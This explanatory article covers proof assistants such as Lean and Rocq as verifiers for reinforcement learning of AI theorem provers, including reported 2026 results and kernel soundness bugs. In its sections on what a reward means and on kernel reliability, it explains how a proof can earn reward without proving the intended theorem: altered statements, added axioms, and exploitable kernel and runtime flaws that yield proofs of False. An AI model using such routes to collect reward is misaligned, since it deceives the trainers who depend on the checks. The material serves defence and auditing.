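# Formal proof assistants as verifiers for reinforcement learning

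## What does a proof assistant check, and how does that become a reward?

A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks that every step of a proof obeys the rules of a logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants to settle doubts about difficult arguments, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. The main systems are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean reference manual. Lean's community library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, had more than 270,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors by June 2026, according to a talk from the Lean project.

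In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In most subjects, scoring is the least reliable step. Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and a model acting as judge can accept a fluent but wrong argument. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant can score the attempt, and its verdict covers every case of the statement. The value of that verdict depends on exactly what the proof assistant checks, which is easiest to see with a very small theorem.

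### From a script to a proof term

Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, begins with this one:

`theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p`

Here p and q are any two propositions, hp is a proof of p, and hq is a proof of q. The claim, which comes after the last colon, is "p and q and p", which Lean parses as p ∧ (q ∧ p). This line is the formal statement, and a proof has to follow it. Users mostly write proofs as scripts of tactics, which are commands that each build part of the proof automatically. Two tactics are enough to prove this claim. `apply And.intro` splits a goal of the form "A and B" into the goals A and B, and `exact hp` closes a goal by giving hp as its proof.

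| Line of the script | Goals still open afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | p ∧ (q ∧ p) |
| `apply And.intro` | p, and q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | q ∧ p |
| `apply And.intro` | q, and p |
| `exact hq` | p |
| `exact hp` | none |

None of these lines reaches the part of Lean that decides whether the proof is valid. The elaborator, which turns what a user writes into fully explicit terms, runs the tactics and assembles their results. Brown CS1715's *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, a set of university course notes, describes tactics as functions from proof states to expressions, and adds that Lean's record of a finished theorem keeps no trace of them. What remains is a proof term:

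`fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`

This term is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, with their proofs, hp and hq, and returns the proofs bundled in the order hp, hq, hp. In Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type of natural numbers, so checking a proof means checking a type. The kernel, a small program at the core of the system, does this from the inside out. It infers a proof of q ∧ p from hq and hp, then infers a proof of p ∧ (q ∧ p) from hp and that result. It then compares the inferred type with the statement the user declared. The two match, so Lean adds the theorem to the library. If the script had produced ⟨hq, hq, hp⟩, the kernel would have inferred q ∧ (q ∧ p), found a mismatch and rejected the term.

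Tactics can therefore be arbitrarily complicated or buggy. Nobody needs to trust them, ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, because they must still produce a term in the kernel's language. The tutorial also gives a two-line script for the same theorem, which produces exactly the same term. This is attractive for reinforcement learning because the check is the same whether a model reaches a proof by insight, imitation or luck.

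Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. At every goal, a person or model looking for a proof has to choose a tactic and perhaps one of the hundreds of thousands of lemmas in Mathlib, along with values for the lemma's variables. Each choice can create new goals that require further choices, so the number of possible scripts grows exponentially with their length. The kernel receives a finished term in which all those choices are already made, so it only has to follow them. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents an independent checker that can verify all of Mathlib and runs only 20 to 50% slower than the original kernel.

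Checking a proof can be slow, because a short term can require a long computation. According to the Lean manual, specially crafted code can even keep the type checker running forever. Trainers therefore set a time limit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gave each attempt 15 seconds and counted anything slower as a failure. A failed check thus means only that Lean accepted no proof within the limit. The statement may still be true, and the attempted argument may even be correct.

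### Two ways to protect the logic

Lean and Rocq both use logics descended from the calculus of constructions, and both keep the proof term, so someone who distrusts the system can export the term and recheck it with their own program. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) contrasts this design, named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, with the LCF architecture behind his own system, Isabelle.

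That other design came from a shortage of memory. In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF stored whole proofs, which filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than one megabyte. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner had the program carry out each step and then discard it, keeping only the theorem. To stop other code from forging theorems, he made "theorem" a protected data type. Its starting values are the axioms, its only operations are the rules of inference, and the programming language's type checker blocks every other way of making one. Isabelle and HOL Light use this design, so only the kernel can create a theorem, and they ordinarily keep no proof term. Paulson (2025), in *Why don't you use dependent types?*, calls stored proof objects "a huge waste of space".

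Either design works for a plain accept-or-reject reward, since in both of them a faulty tactic cannot produce a theorem by accident. They differ in how easily the result can be checked independently. Paulson grants that a sceptic has to trust the kernel in the LCF design, because the system issues no certificate that others could check. A trainer who uses Lean can save the accepted terms and run them through kernels that other people wrote, in Rust or in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree, one of them has a bug. Such checks may matter more for training than for ordinary mathematics, because a model under optimization submits far more attempts than any human user and is rewarded for every wrong acceptance. Lean is also where most of this work happens. The citation for a 2025 software award from the programming-languages group of the computing society ACM, quoted in the Lean talk, describes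 Lean as the de facto choice for AI systems that reason mathematically.

### The training loop

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the loop in a simple form. Later provers have overtaken it, but it remains a clear example. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, began with a model that had already learned from existing Lean proofs, and then ran rounds of this kind:

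1. The trainer samples a formal statement from a stock of theorems.
2. The model writes a group of candidate proofs for it, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. Lean checks each candidate. An accepted proof earns 1 and any other earns 0, a scheme known as a binary reward.
4. A policy-gradient method, an algorithm that shifts a model's output probabilities in the direction of higher reward, makes the accepted proofs more probable and the rejected ones less so. The next round starts from the updated model.

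Two similar attempts at a competition problem in their paper earn different rewards. The problem is to prove that the roots of (2x+3)(x−4) + (2x+3)(x−6) = 0 add up to 7/2, for complex x. Both attempts factor the equation in the same way and split it into the same two cases. One finishes each case with the tactic `linarith`, which requires ordered numbers. The complex numbers aren't ordered, so Lean reports an error and the attempt earns 0. The other uses `linear_combination` in the same two places and earns 1.

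The policy-gradient method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

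Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which makes the standard deviation about 0.433. Each accepted proof then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two gains and the six losses cancel exactly. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n gets +1.62 and −0.54, and nothing else changes.)

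The algorithm then adjusts the model's probabilities in proportion to these numbers, raising them for every token in the two accepted proofs and lowering them for every token in the other six. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained provers in the same way with 32 attempts per theorem, removed the incentive to move a token's probability more than 20% from its previous value. It also gave failed proofs a negative reward, where DeepSeek gave zero. Under GRPO that choice makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any two distinct reward values.

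Rarer outcomes in a group get larger advantages. If only one proof in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and if only one fails, its advantage is about −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the update is zero too. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups". If a model proves a theorem with probability p and its attempts are independent, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a theorem that the model proves one time in four, about 10% of groups of eight are silent. For one that it proves one time in a hundred, about 92% of groups of eight are silent, as are 72% of groups of 32.

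This is why Xin and colleagues, before training began, kept only the roughly 4,500 theorems that the starting model proved with a moderate success rate over several attempts. *DAPO* (2025) instead oversamples during training and discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. This can require many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number needed to collect at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 10 attempts at a success rate of 10% and about 100 at 1%. The supply of useful theorems also shrinks as the model improves. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts on which every attempt succeeds grows steadily.

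When all eight attempts fail, the lack of a learning signal comes from GRPO's comparison within the group, not from the proof assistant. An algorithm that compares each score with a fixed number could still make the failed attempts less likely, but it would have no accepted proof to reinforce. That seems to me too small a gain to change the conclusion that a binary reward mostly strengthens what the model can already do occasionally. A binary reward also spreads credit evenly across an attempt, so a proof with one bad line at the end earns the same 0 as gibberish. Some researchers have tried denser rewards for this reason.

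### Whole proofs and single steps

In the loop above, the model writes a complete proof before Lean checks anything. This approach, called whole-proof generation, treats proving as a kind of code completion. The alternative is to generate one tactic at a time. Lean runs each tactic and returns the remaining goals, which the model uses to propose the next tactic. A search program keeps a tree of partial proofs and decides which branch to extend.

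The step-by-step prover always works from the true state of the proof, but it has to communicate with Lean constantly and can require enormous searches. Zhang and colleagues cite one system with a search budget of more than 2 million. Whole-proof generation takes a predictable amount of computation and lets the model plan ahead, but the model has to guess which goals remain after each line, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the proof fail.

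DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 combined the two when searching for proofs after training. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean checks it. If there is an error, the program keeps the proof up to the first error, adds the goals Lean reports as a comment, and asks the model to continue. The search can also return to earlier points in the proof, and it favours branches that reach new goals. This novelty bonus affects only the search, and the reward used in training was still Lean's 0 or 1 for the complete proof.

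### What a reward of 1 means

A model gets a reward of 1 when a pipeline of programs reports that its proof was accepted. This guarantees a proof of the intended theorem only if the kernel is sound, the pipeline gives the kernel the right object, and the formal statement expresses what its author meant.

A proof assistant is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. This requires a consistent logic and a kernel that implements it correctly. Kernels are small, which makes them easier to get right, but people have still found bugs in them.

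The checking pipeline is everything around the kernel that turns a model's output into a reward: parsing, compiling, comparing statements, and looking for unproved steps and added axioms. The kernel checks only the term and statement it receives. In a discussion that Nowak (2025) started on the Lean community's chat, Henrik Böving pointed out that the elaborator doesn't need to be trusted for the proof itself, but it could mistranslate the statement, and the kernel would then certify a correct proof of something else. The Lean manual's advice on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and recommends much stricter checks for both than a successful compile.

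No kernel can test the remaining condition, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language. If the definitions or the statement are wrong, Paulson writes, "the proofs mean nothing". He worried about this less in mathematics, where the definitions are already given, than in modelling the real world. That view was reasonable in 2022, when people wrote most formal statements by hand, but it is less reassuring for training sets. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to translate competition problems into Lean and obtained some 890,000 formal statements from two sources. The check they describe is that the translations compile, but a statement can compile and still differ in meaning from the original problem.

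## What has training against proof assistants achieved?

Researchers trained models against proof assistants for years before most of them settled on Lean. TacticToe, which Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban began publishing on in 2017, learned from human proofs in HOL4 which tactic to try next, and eventually proved about two thirds of the theorems in that system's standard library. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues at Google released HOList, an environment built on HOL Light where a prover could learn from its own proofs. In 2020 Polu and Sutskever at OpenAI introduced GPT-f, a language model that proved theorems in Metamath, a system with a very simple logic. Metamath's users added some of GPT-f's short proofs to their library. Wu and colleagues (2022) used a model to translate competition problems into formal statements in Isabelle, then trained a prover on the proofs it found for them, in *Autoformalization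 with Large Language Models*. These projects already had the main parts of the later method, but their models were small and they had few statements to practise on.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof overcame the shortage of statements. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

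Many of those translations were wrong, but the errors did less damage than one might expect because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. If a translation drops the condition that n is positive and becomes false as a result, a proof of its negation is still valid, and Lean accepts it. The model then trains on a different problem from the one intended, but it doesn't learn a false inference.

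The prover is a network of about 3 billion parameters, small compared with most language models. It learned first from general code and mathematical text, then from human proofs in Mathlib, and finally from Lean's checks of its own proof attempts. It builds proofs one tactic at a time, using a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The network guides the search by proposing tactics and estimating how many more steps the proof will need. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the proof must establish all of them, and the search scores the position by the hardest one.

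AlphaProof keeps training after it receives a difficult problem. A language model writes many variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and the prover runs its reinforcement learning loop on them. The prover earns rewards on some of these variants even while it earns none on the target. On a collection of past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about 44% with 12 hours of search per problem on one TPU, Google's AI chip. It solved about 58% with 500 TPU-days of training on variants for each problem, a thousand times as much computation.

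DeepMind entered AlphaProof in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems worth seven points each. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved the number theory problem and both algebra problems, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, which earned a silver medal and was one point short of gold. However, AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants get nine hours over two days for all six problems.

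### The provers of 2025 and 2026

Most later systems build on large language models that reason at length in ordinary language while they write Lean. Kimina-Prover Preview, from the Numina and Kimi teams, alternates blocks of informal reasoning with fragments of Lean code. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks a theorem into subgoals, proves them separately and learns from the assembled proofs. Princeton's Goedel-Prover-V2 trains on synthetic problems of increasing difficulty and learns to repair a proof from Lean's error messages. Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, proves a theorem lemma by lemma, calling Lean and searching Mathlib along the way. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a search over Lean proofs with lemmas that a model first drafts in ordinary language.

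The Chinese company Meituan describes a particularly complete version of this method in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time, and it learns three tasks. It translates a problem into Lean, and a second model discards translations that change the meaning. It then attempts a whole proof and revises it after each error report. If the revisions fail, it writes a sketch, in which the main proof is complete but relies on helper lemmas that are not yet proved, and it tries to prove the lemmas one by one. Training alternates between imitating successful attempts and reinforcement learning. The pipeline also rejects proofs that alter the theorem or add axioms, since such proofs can earn a reward without proving the original theorem.

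Most published comparisons use two benchmarks, miniF2F and PutnamBench. The test half of miniF2F has 244 statements, mostly from school competitions and olympiads. PutnamBench has more than 600 statements from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, although the number has changed between versions. Both benchmarks have contained faulty statements. Each row below gives the developers' own figures.

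| System | miniF2F test | Budget per problem | PutnamBench | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B (2025) | 80.7% | 8,192 attempts | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B (2025) | 88.9% | 8,192 attempts | 49 problems (7%) | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B (2025) | 90.4% | 32 attempts, with self-correction | 86 problems (13%) | 184 attempts, with self-correction |
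| Aristotle (2025) | – | – | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | – | – | 88% | about 10 GPU-days |
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) | 97.1% | 72 attempts | 41.5% | at most 220 attempts |

A dash means that the system's main report gives no comparable score. Harmonic's report on Aristotle concentrates on the olympiad.

Scores depend on the number of attempts allowed, because a benchmark counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model proves a theorem with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of proving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly prove the theorem in 8,192 attempts, but has only a 7% chance in 72. Going from 88.9% with 8,192 attempts to 97.1% with 72 is therefore a much larger improvement than gaining eight percentage points with the same number of attempts.

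What counts as one attempt has also expanded. For Kimina-Prover Preview it was a single proof written without help from Lean, while for LongCat-Flash-Prover it can include several rounds of compiling and revising. Seed-Prover 1.5 has no comparable attempt count for the table because its developers limited computing time instead. Its 88% on PutnamBench is the highest score here, but these figures don't show how it would compare with LongCat-Flash-Prover on an equal budget.

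The table also doesn't show how much of each score comes from the reward, because the developers changed the base model, the training data and the search along with it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the reward's effect in a smaller experiment, *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They took two finished provers with 7 billion parameters and trained them further, with Lean's verdict as the main reward. They trained each model only on statements it had proved in one to four of eight attempts, which left 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for the other. At 128 attempts, the Kimina-based prover gained 3.2 points on miniF2F, and the DeepSeek-based prover gained 2.0 points, reaching 78.2%.

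The Kimina version scored 70.4% with 128 attempts, nearly matching the original's 70.8% with 1,024. This fits the view that a binary reward mostly makes occasional successes more frequent. But the comparison slightly overstates the reward's effect, because the new models were trained before reinforcement learning to imitate corrected proofs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, unlike the originals, could read Lean's error messages and try again within an attempt.

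Now that systems can solve nearly all of miniF2F, Lean's developers have opened a leaderboard of harder formalization problems. They prefer problems with a published informal solution, and a program checks every submission. This makes systems somewhat easier to compare, although their budgets may still differ.

### Research results delivered as Lean code

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to publish new mathematics with Lean code attached, but the code does not always cover a paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 papers in October. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalizing mathematics, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its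 Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Other companies formalized theorems that people had already proved. Anthropic generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to compile them and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

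The most important of these results came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at the negative even integers. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's release also covers the corresponding claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper.

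According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof starts from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of linked transformations, and he credits Claude with determining how many links were needed. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

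Other people could check the proof without understanding it, so that admission mattered much less than it would in an ordinary submission, where it would be a reason for referees to stop reading. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof one day after its release. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

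Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, and one independent kernel checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. Both men ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the results came from the kernels, not from the agent's judgment. The records are public, and anyone with enough memory can run the kernels again.

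Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and a more readable one about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the code. Volunteers had been able to cut at most 8% of the original by deleting unused parts. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old module boundaries, and grouped it into definitions again. Some parts needed new mathematics. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition.

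A proof assistant is unusually helpful for shortening proofs. A mathematician who shortens a long proof by 99% would normally have to persuade readers that nothing is missing. Here the theorem statements stayed identical, so the kernel could check whether the shortened proofs were complete.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one necessary arithmetic bound unproved. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer reconstructions, each more than 1,100 pages and written with considerable help from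 AI, and reports that no independent person had fully reviewed them by 1 December.

These gaps in the prose do not weaken the formal proof, but they mean that mathematicians have the result and still lack most of what they usually want from a proof, such as methods they can reuse.

The same article reports that on 29 November Axiom announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields. Its Lean code compiles, but it takes three theorems from the literature as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems. The extension is therefore less well established than Alpöge's result, whose Lean code also compiles.

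The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution of the Riemann Hypothesis, but by early December it had not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules predate such uses of AI (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize*, 2026). The rules also require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

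### How much of this comes from the reward?

The developers of AlphaProof and the open provers have published how they trained their models, and the reward depends partly on whether Lean accepts a proof. No comparable account exists for the Riemann proof. The announcement did not specify the version of Claude that Alpöge had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The outlet's December article calls it an internal version. Sernau said that he could not disclose much about how he had shortened the proof.

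The Riemann proof is strong evidence that filtering a model's output through Lean works at enormous scale, but it is weak evidence about training with formal rewards until Anthropic says more. A model that writes millions of lines of working Lean has probably had a great deal of practice, and Anthropic may have rewarded this one for proofs that Lean accepted. However, a model can also use Lean only as a tool while it works, compiling a draft, reading the errors and trying again. Lean then filters what the model produces without having shaped the model itself.

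Olympiad results give another reason for caution. According to a timeline from Lean's developers, Aristotle reached the gold standard at the 2025 IMO and ByteDance's first Seed-Prover reached silver, both using Lean. An experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini also reached gold in that contest, without a proof assistant. Each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded Gemini's solutions, and former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its model's. A year earlier, Google's entry had needed human translators and days of computation to win silver.

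So olympiad mathematics does not require a proof assistant. But neither company has said whether formal rewards helped train the general models. Google said it had trained Gemini partly on theorem-proving data, which could mean formal proofs, informal ones or both. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning.

The clearest advantage of the Lean systems was that Lean could check their answers. Human graders can agree on marks for a handful of olympiad solutions, each a few pages long, but they could not have checked Alpöge's 17 million lines or the millions of attempts that a prover makes in training.

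## How reliable is the kernel?

Confidence in Alpöge's proof comes from the kernels that accepted it. But in July 2026, four months before he released the proof, Lean's official kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number N and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace it with 3N + 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a soundness bug, a flaw that lets someone prove a false statement.

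### Why one false theorem is enough

A soundness bug may sit in a corner of the system that no mathematician ever uses, and it still endangers every theorem. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which is a type with no values at all. To prove something from a hypothesis h, one can go through all the ways in which h could have come about and deal with each. `False` has no such ways, so the proof is over before it begins:

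`theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim`

The kernel is right to accept this line, which is harmless as long as nobody can supply h, a proof of `False`. If a bug lets someone construct h without assumptions, the same line proves the Riemann Hypothesis and could equally prove its negation. A proof of any other false theorem quickly leads to `False` too. For example, Lean can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so a proof of 0 = 1 yields h in one step.

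A fault in the kernel can lie in its logic or in the program that implements that logic. An inconsistent logic would put the whole library in doubt, while a programming mistake usually requires only patching the kernel and rechecking existing proofs. Lean's 2026 bugs were programming mistakes.

### Lean's record in 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the release notes (2026) for Lean 4.32.1, which fixed it on 22 July. A finished proof must not refer to a hypothesis that nobody has stated. *CVE-2026-72711*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, explains that the kernel checked for this in ordinary definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A program could therefore introduce `False` as a temporary hypothesis, discard it, and still use that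 hypothesis as a proof of `False`.

Only a malicious metaprogram could exploit the bug. A metaprogram is code that Lean runs while it compiles a file, in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers pointed out that such a program already has more direct ways to make the system accept bad proofs. They recommend checking untrusted proofs with comparator, a separate tool that the bug did not affect.

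The Collatz bug was more serious because it could also get past comparator. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. This chronology comes from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

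The mistake concerned inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. Lean's kernel generates an auxiliary type to stand in for "list of trees". Some types take a phantom parameter, which none of their values mention. The kernel dropped such parameters when it generated the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. A user could therefore supply an invalid expression and later use it to prove `False`.

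Lean's front end does check that position, so ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel could. The usual audits did not detect the problem. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, demonstrated a proof of 0 = 1 that depended on no axioms and passed at the kernel's strictest setting. Lean's own rechecking program also accepted the proof.

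Version 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with twelve changes to kernel checking. According to Lean's notes (2026), five of them fixed soundness flaws, including the two just described, and a sixth fixed a possible one. The other six made the kernel stricter without fixing a known flaw. The Collatz bug and one other of the five could affect people who relied on comparator without an external checker. In that other bug, the kernel failed to recognise that a type might turn out to be a proposition.

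Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with help from the company's internal models. Version 4.34.0 blocked them on 14 September, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

One route came from a cache. The kernel constantly has to check whether two terms are equal after computation, and its test sometimes fails to recognise a genuine equality. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had already found equal, so after the first two checks it would also accept that A equals C. That result was correct, but it meant that the outcome of a check depended on which checks had come before. With a carefully constructed type, the kernel could get different results at two stages of the same task and generate an induction principle whose stated type disagreed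 with how the principle computed. An OpenAI agent built two distinct exploits from this issue.

Another route came from a wrong default in the kernel. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so it has to stop anyone from extracting data from them. Otherwise one proof could contain the value true and another the value false, which would make true equal to false. Before applying this restriction, the kernel checks whether a type is a proposition. When it could not determine this, it treated the type as not a proposition and did not apply the restriction. The repaired kernel rejects the term in that case.

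The remaining flaw was in the runtime, the code that manages memory while Lean runs. The runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. Someone who forced the counter past its limit could corrupt the object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, they could use the corrupted memory to get a proof of `False` past the kernel, even though the kernel's rules were correct.

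The trusted base is therefore larger than the kernel's source code. The same release will not build against older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them can make Lean unsound in rare cases. Gopinathan had also run a Claude agent on a verified compression program written in Lean. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, according to kirancodes.me. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another runtime flaw, which someone could exploit only by having compiled code do part of the kernel's work.

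Together, these releases fixed eight confirmed soundness flaws in under eight weeks, a startling number for the part of the system that everything else depends on. It is hard to say how many remain, because the count depends on how hard people and models were looking as well as on how many bugs existed. The flaws do show that years of use by mathematicians had been a poor test of the kernel's resistance to attack, since none of the five described above would have affected someone writing proofs in good faith.

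### Rocq's record

Rocq has had similar trouble, mostly with recursion. Suppose a system accepts the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1. Then f(0) = f(0) + 1, and subtracting f(0) from both sides gives 0 = 1. Rocq's kernel therefore contains a guard checker, which accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call takes a smaller piece of the input, so that the recursion must end.

Recognising a "smaller piece" is difficult when functions call one another or take functions as arguments. Rocq (2025) announced a fix for incorrect guard checking in version 9.1. A later bug, recorded in NIST's *CVE-2026-72703 Detail*, involved groups of functions defined together inside another recursive function. The checker checked each function's calls to itself but not the calls between functions, through which an argument could grow. This made it possible to define a value equal to its own successor, as in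 the example above. VulnCheck, a security company that catalogues vulnerabilities, credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding the bug in *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*.

VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order Argument* describes another bug, in which a recursive function passed itself to a second function and the checker did not follow the calls made there. Version 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026) dates to 27 March, included both fixes. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* reports that this version still had a guard-checker bug, found by Yann Leray, in which rewriting a type along an equation changed the information the checker relied on.

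A different bug left a safety check switched off. Rocq, like Lean, arranges types in levels called universes, which prevent a type from containing itself and so block paradoxes like Russell's. A user can turn off the check on these levels inside one module. When the module ended, Rocq restored the user-visible setting, but a second copy of the setting inside the kernel stayed off. Rocq would then report that the check was on while the kernel still accepted paradoxical definitions. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) listed no fix in August, but Vasilev's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that by October Fedora, a Linux distribution, had marked the bug as fixed in its Rocq 9.3.0 packages.

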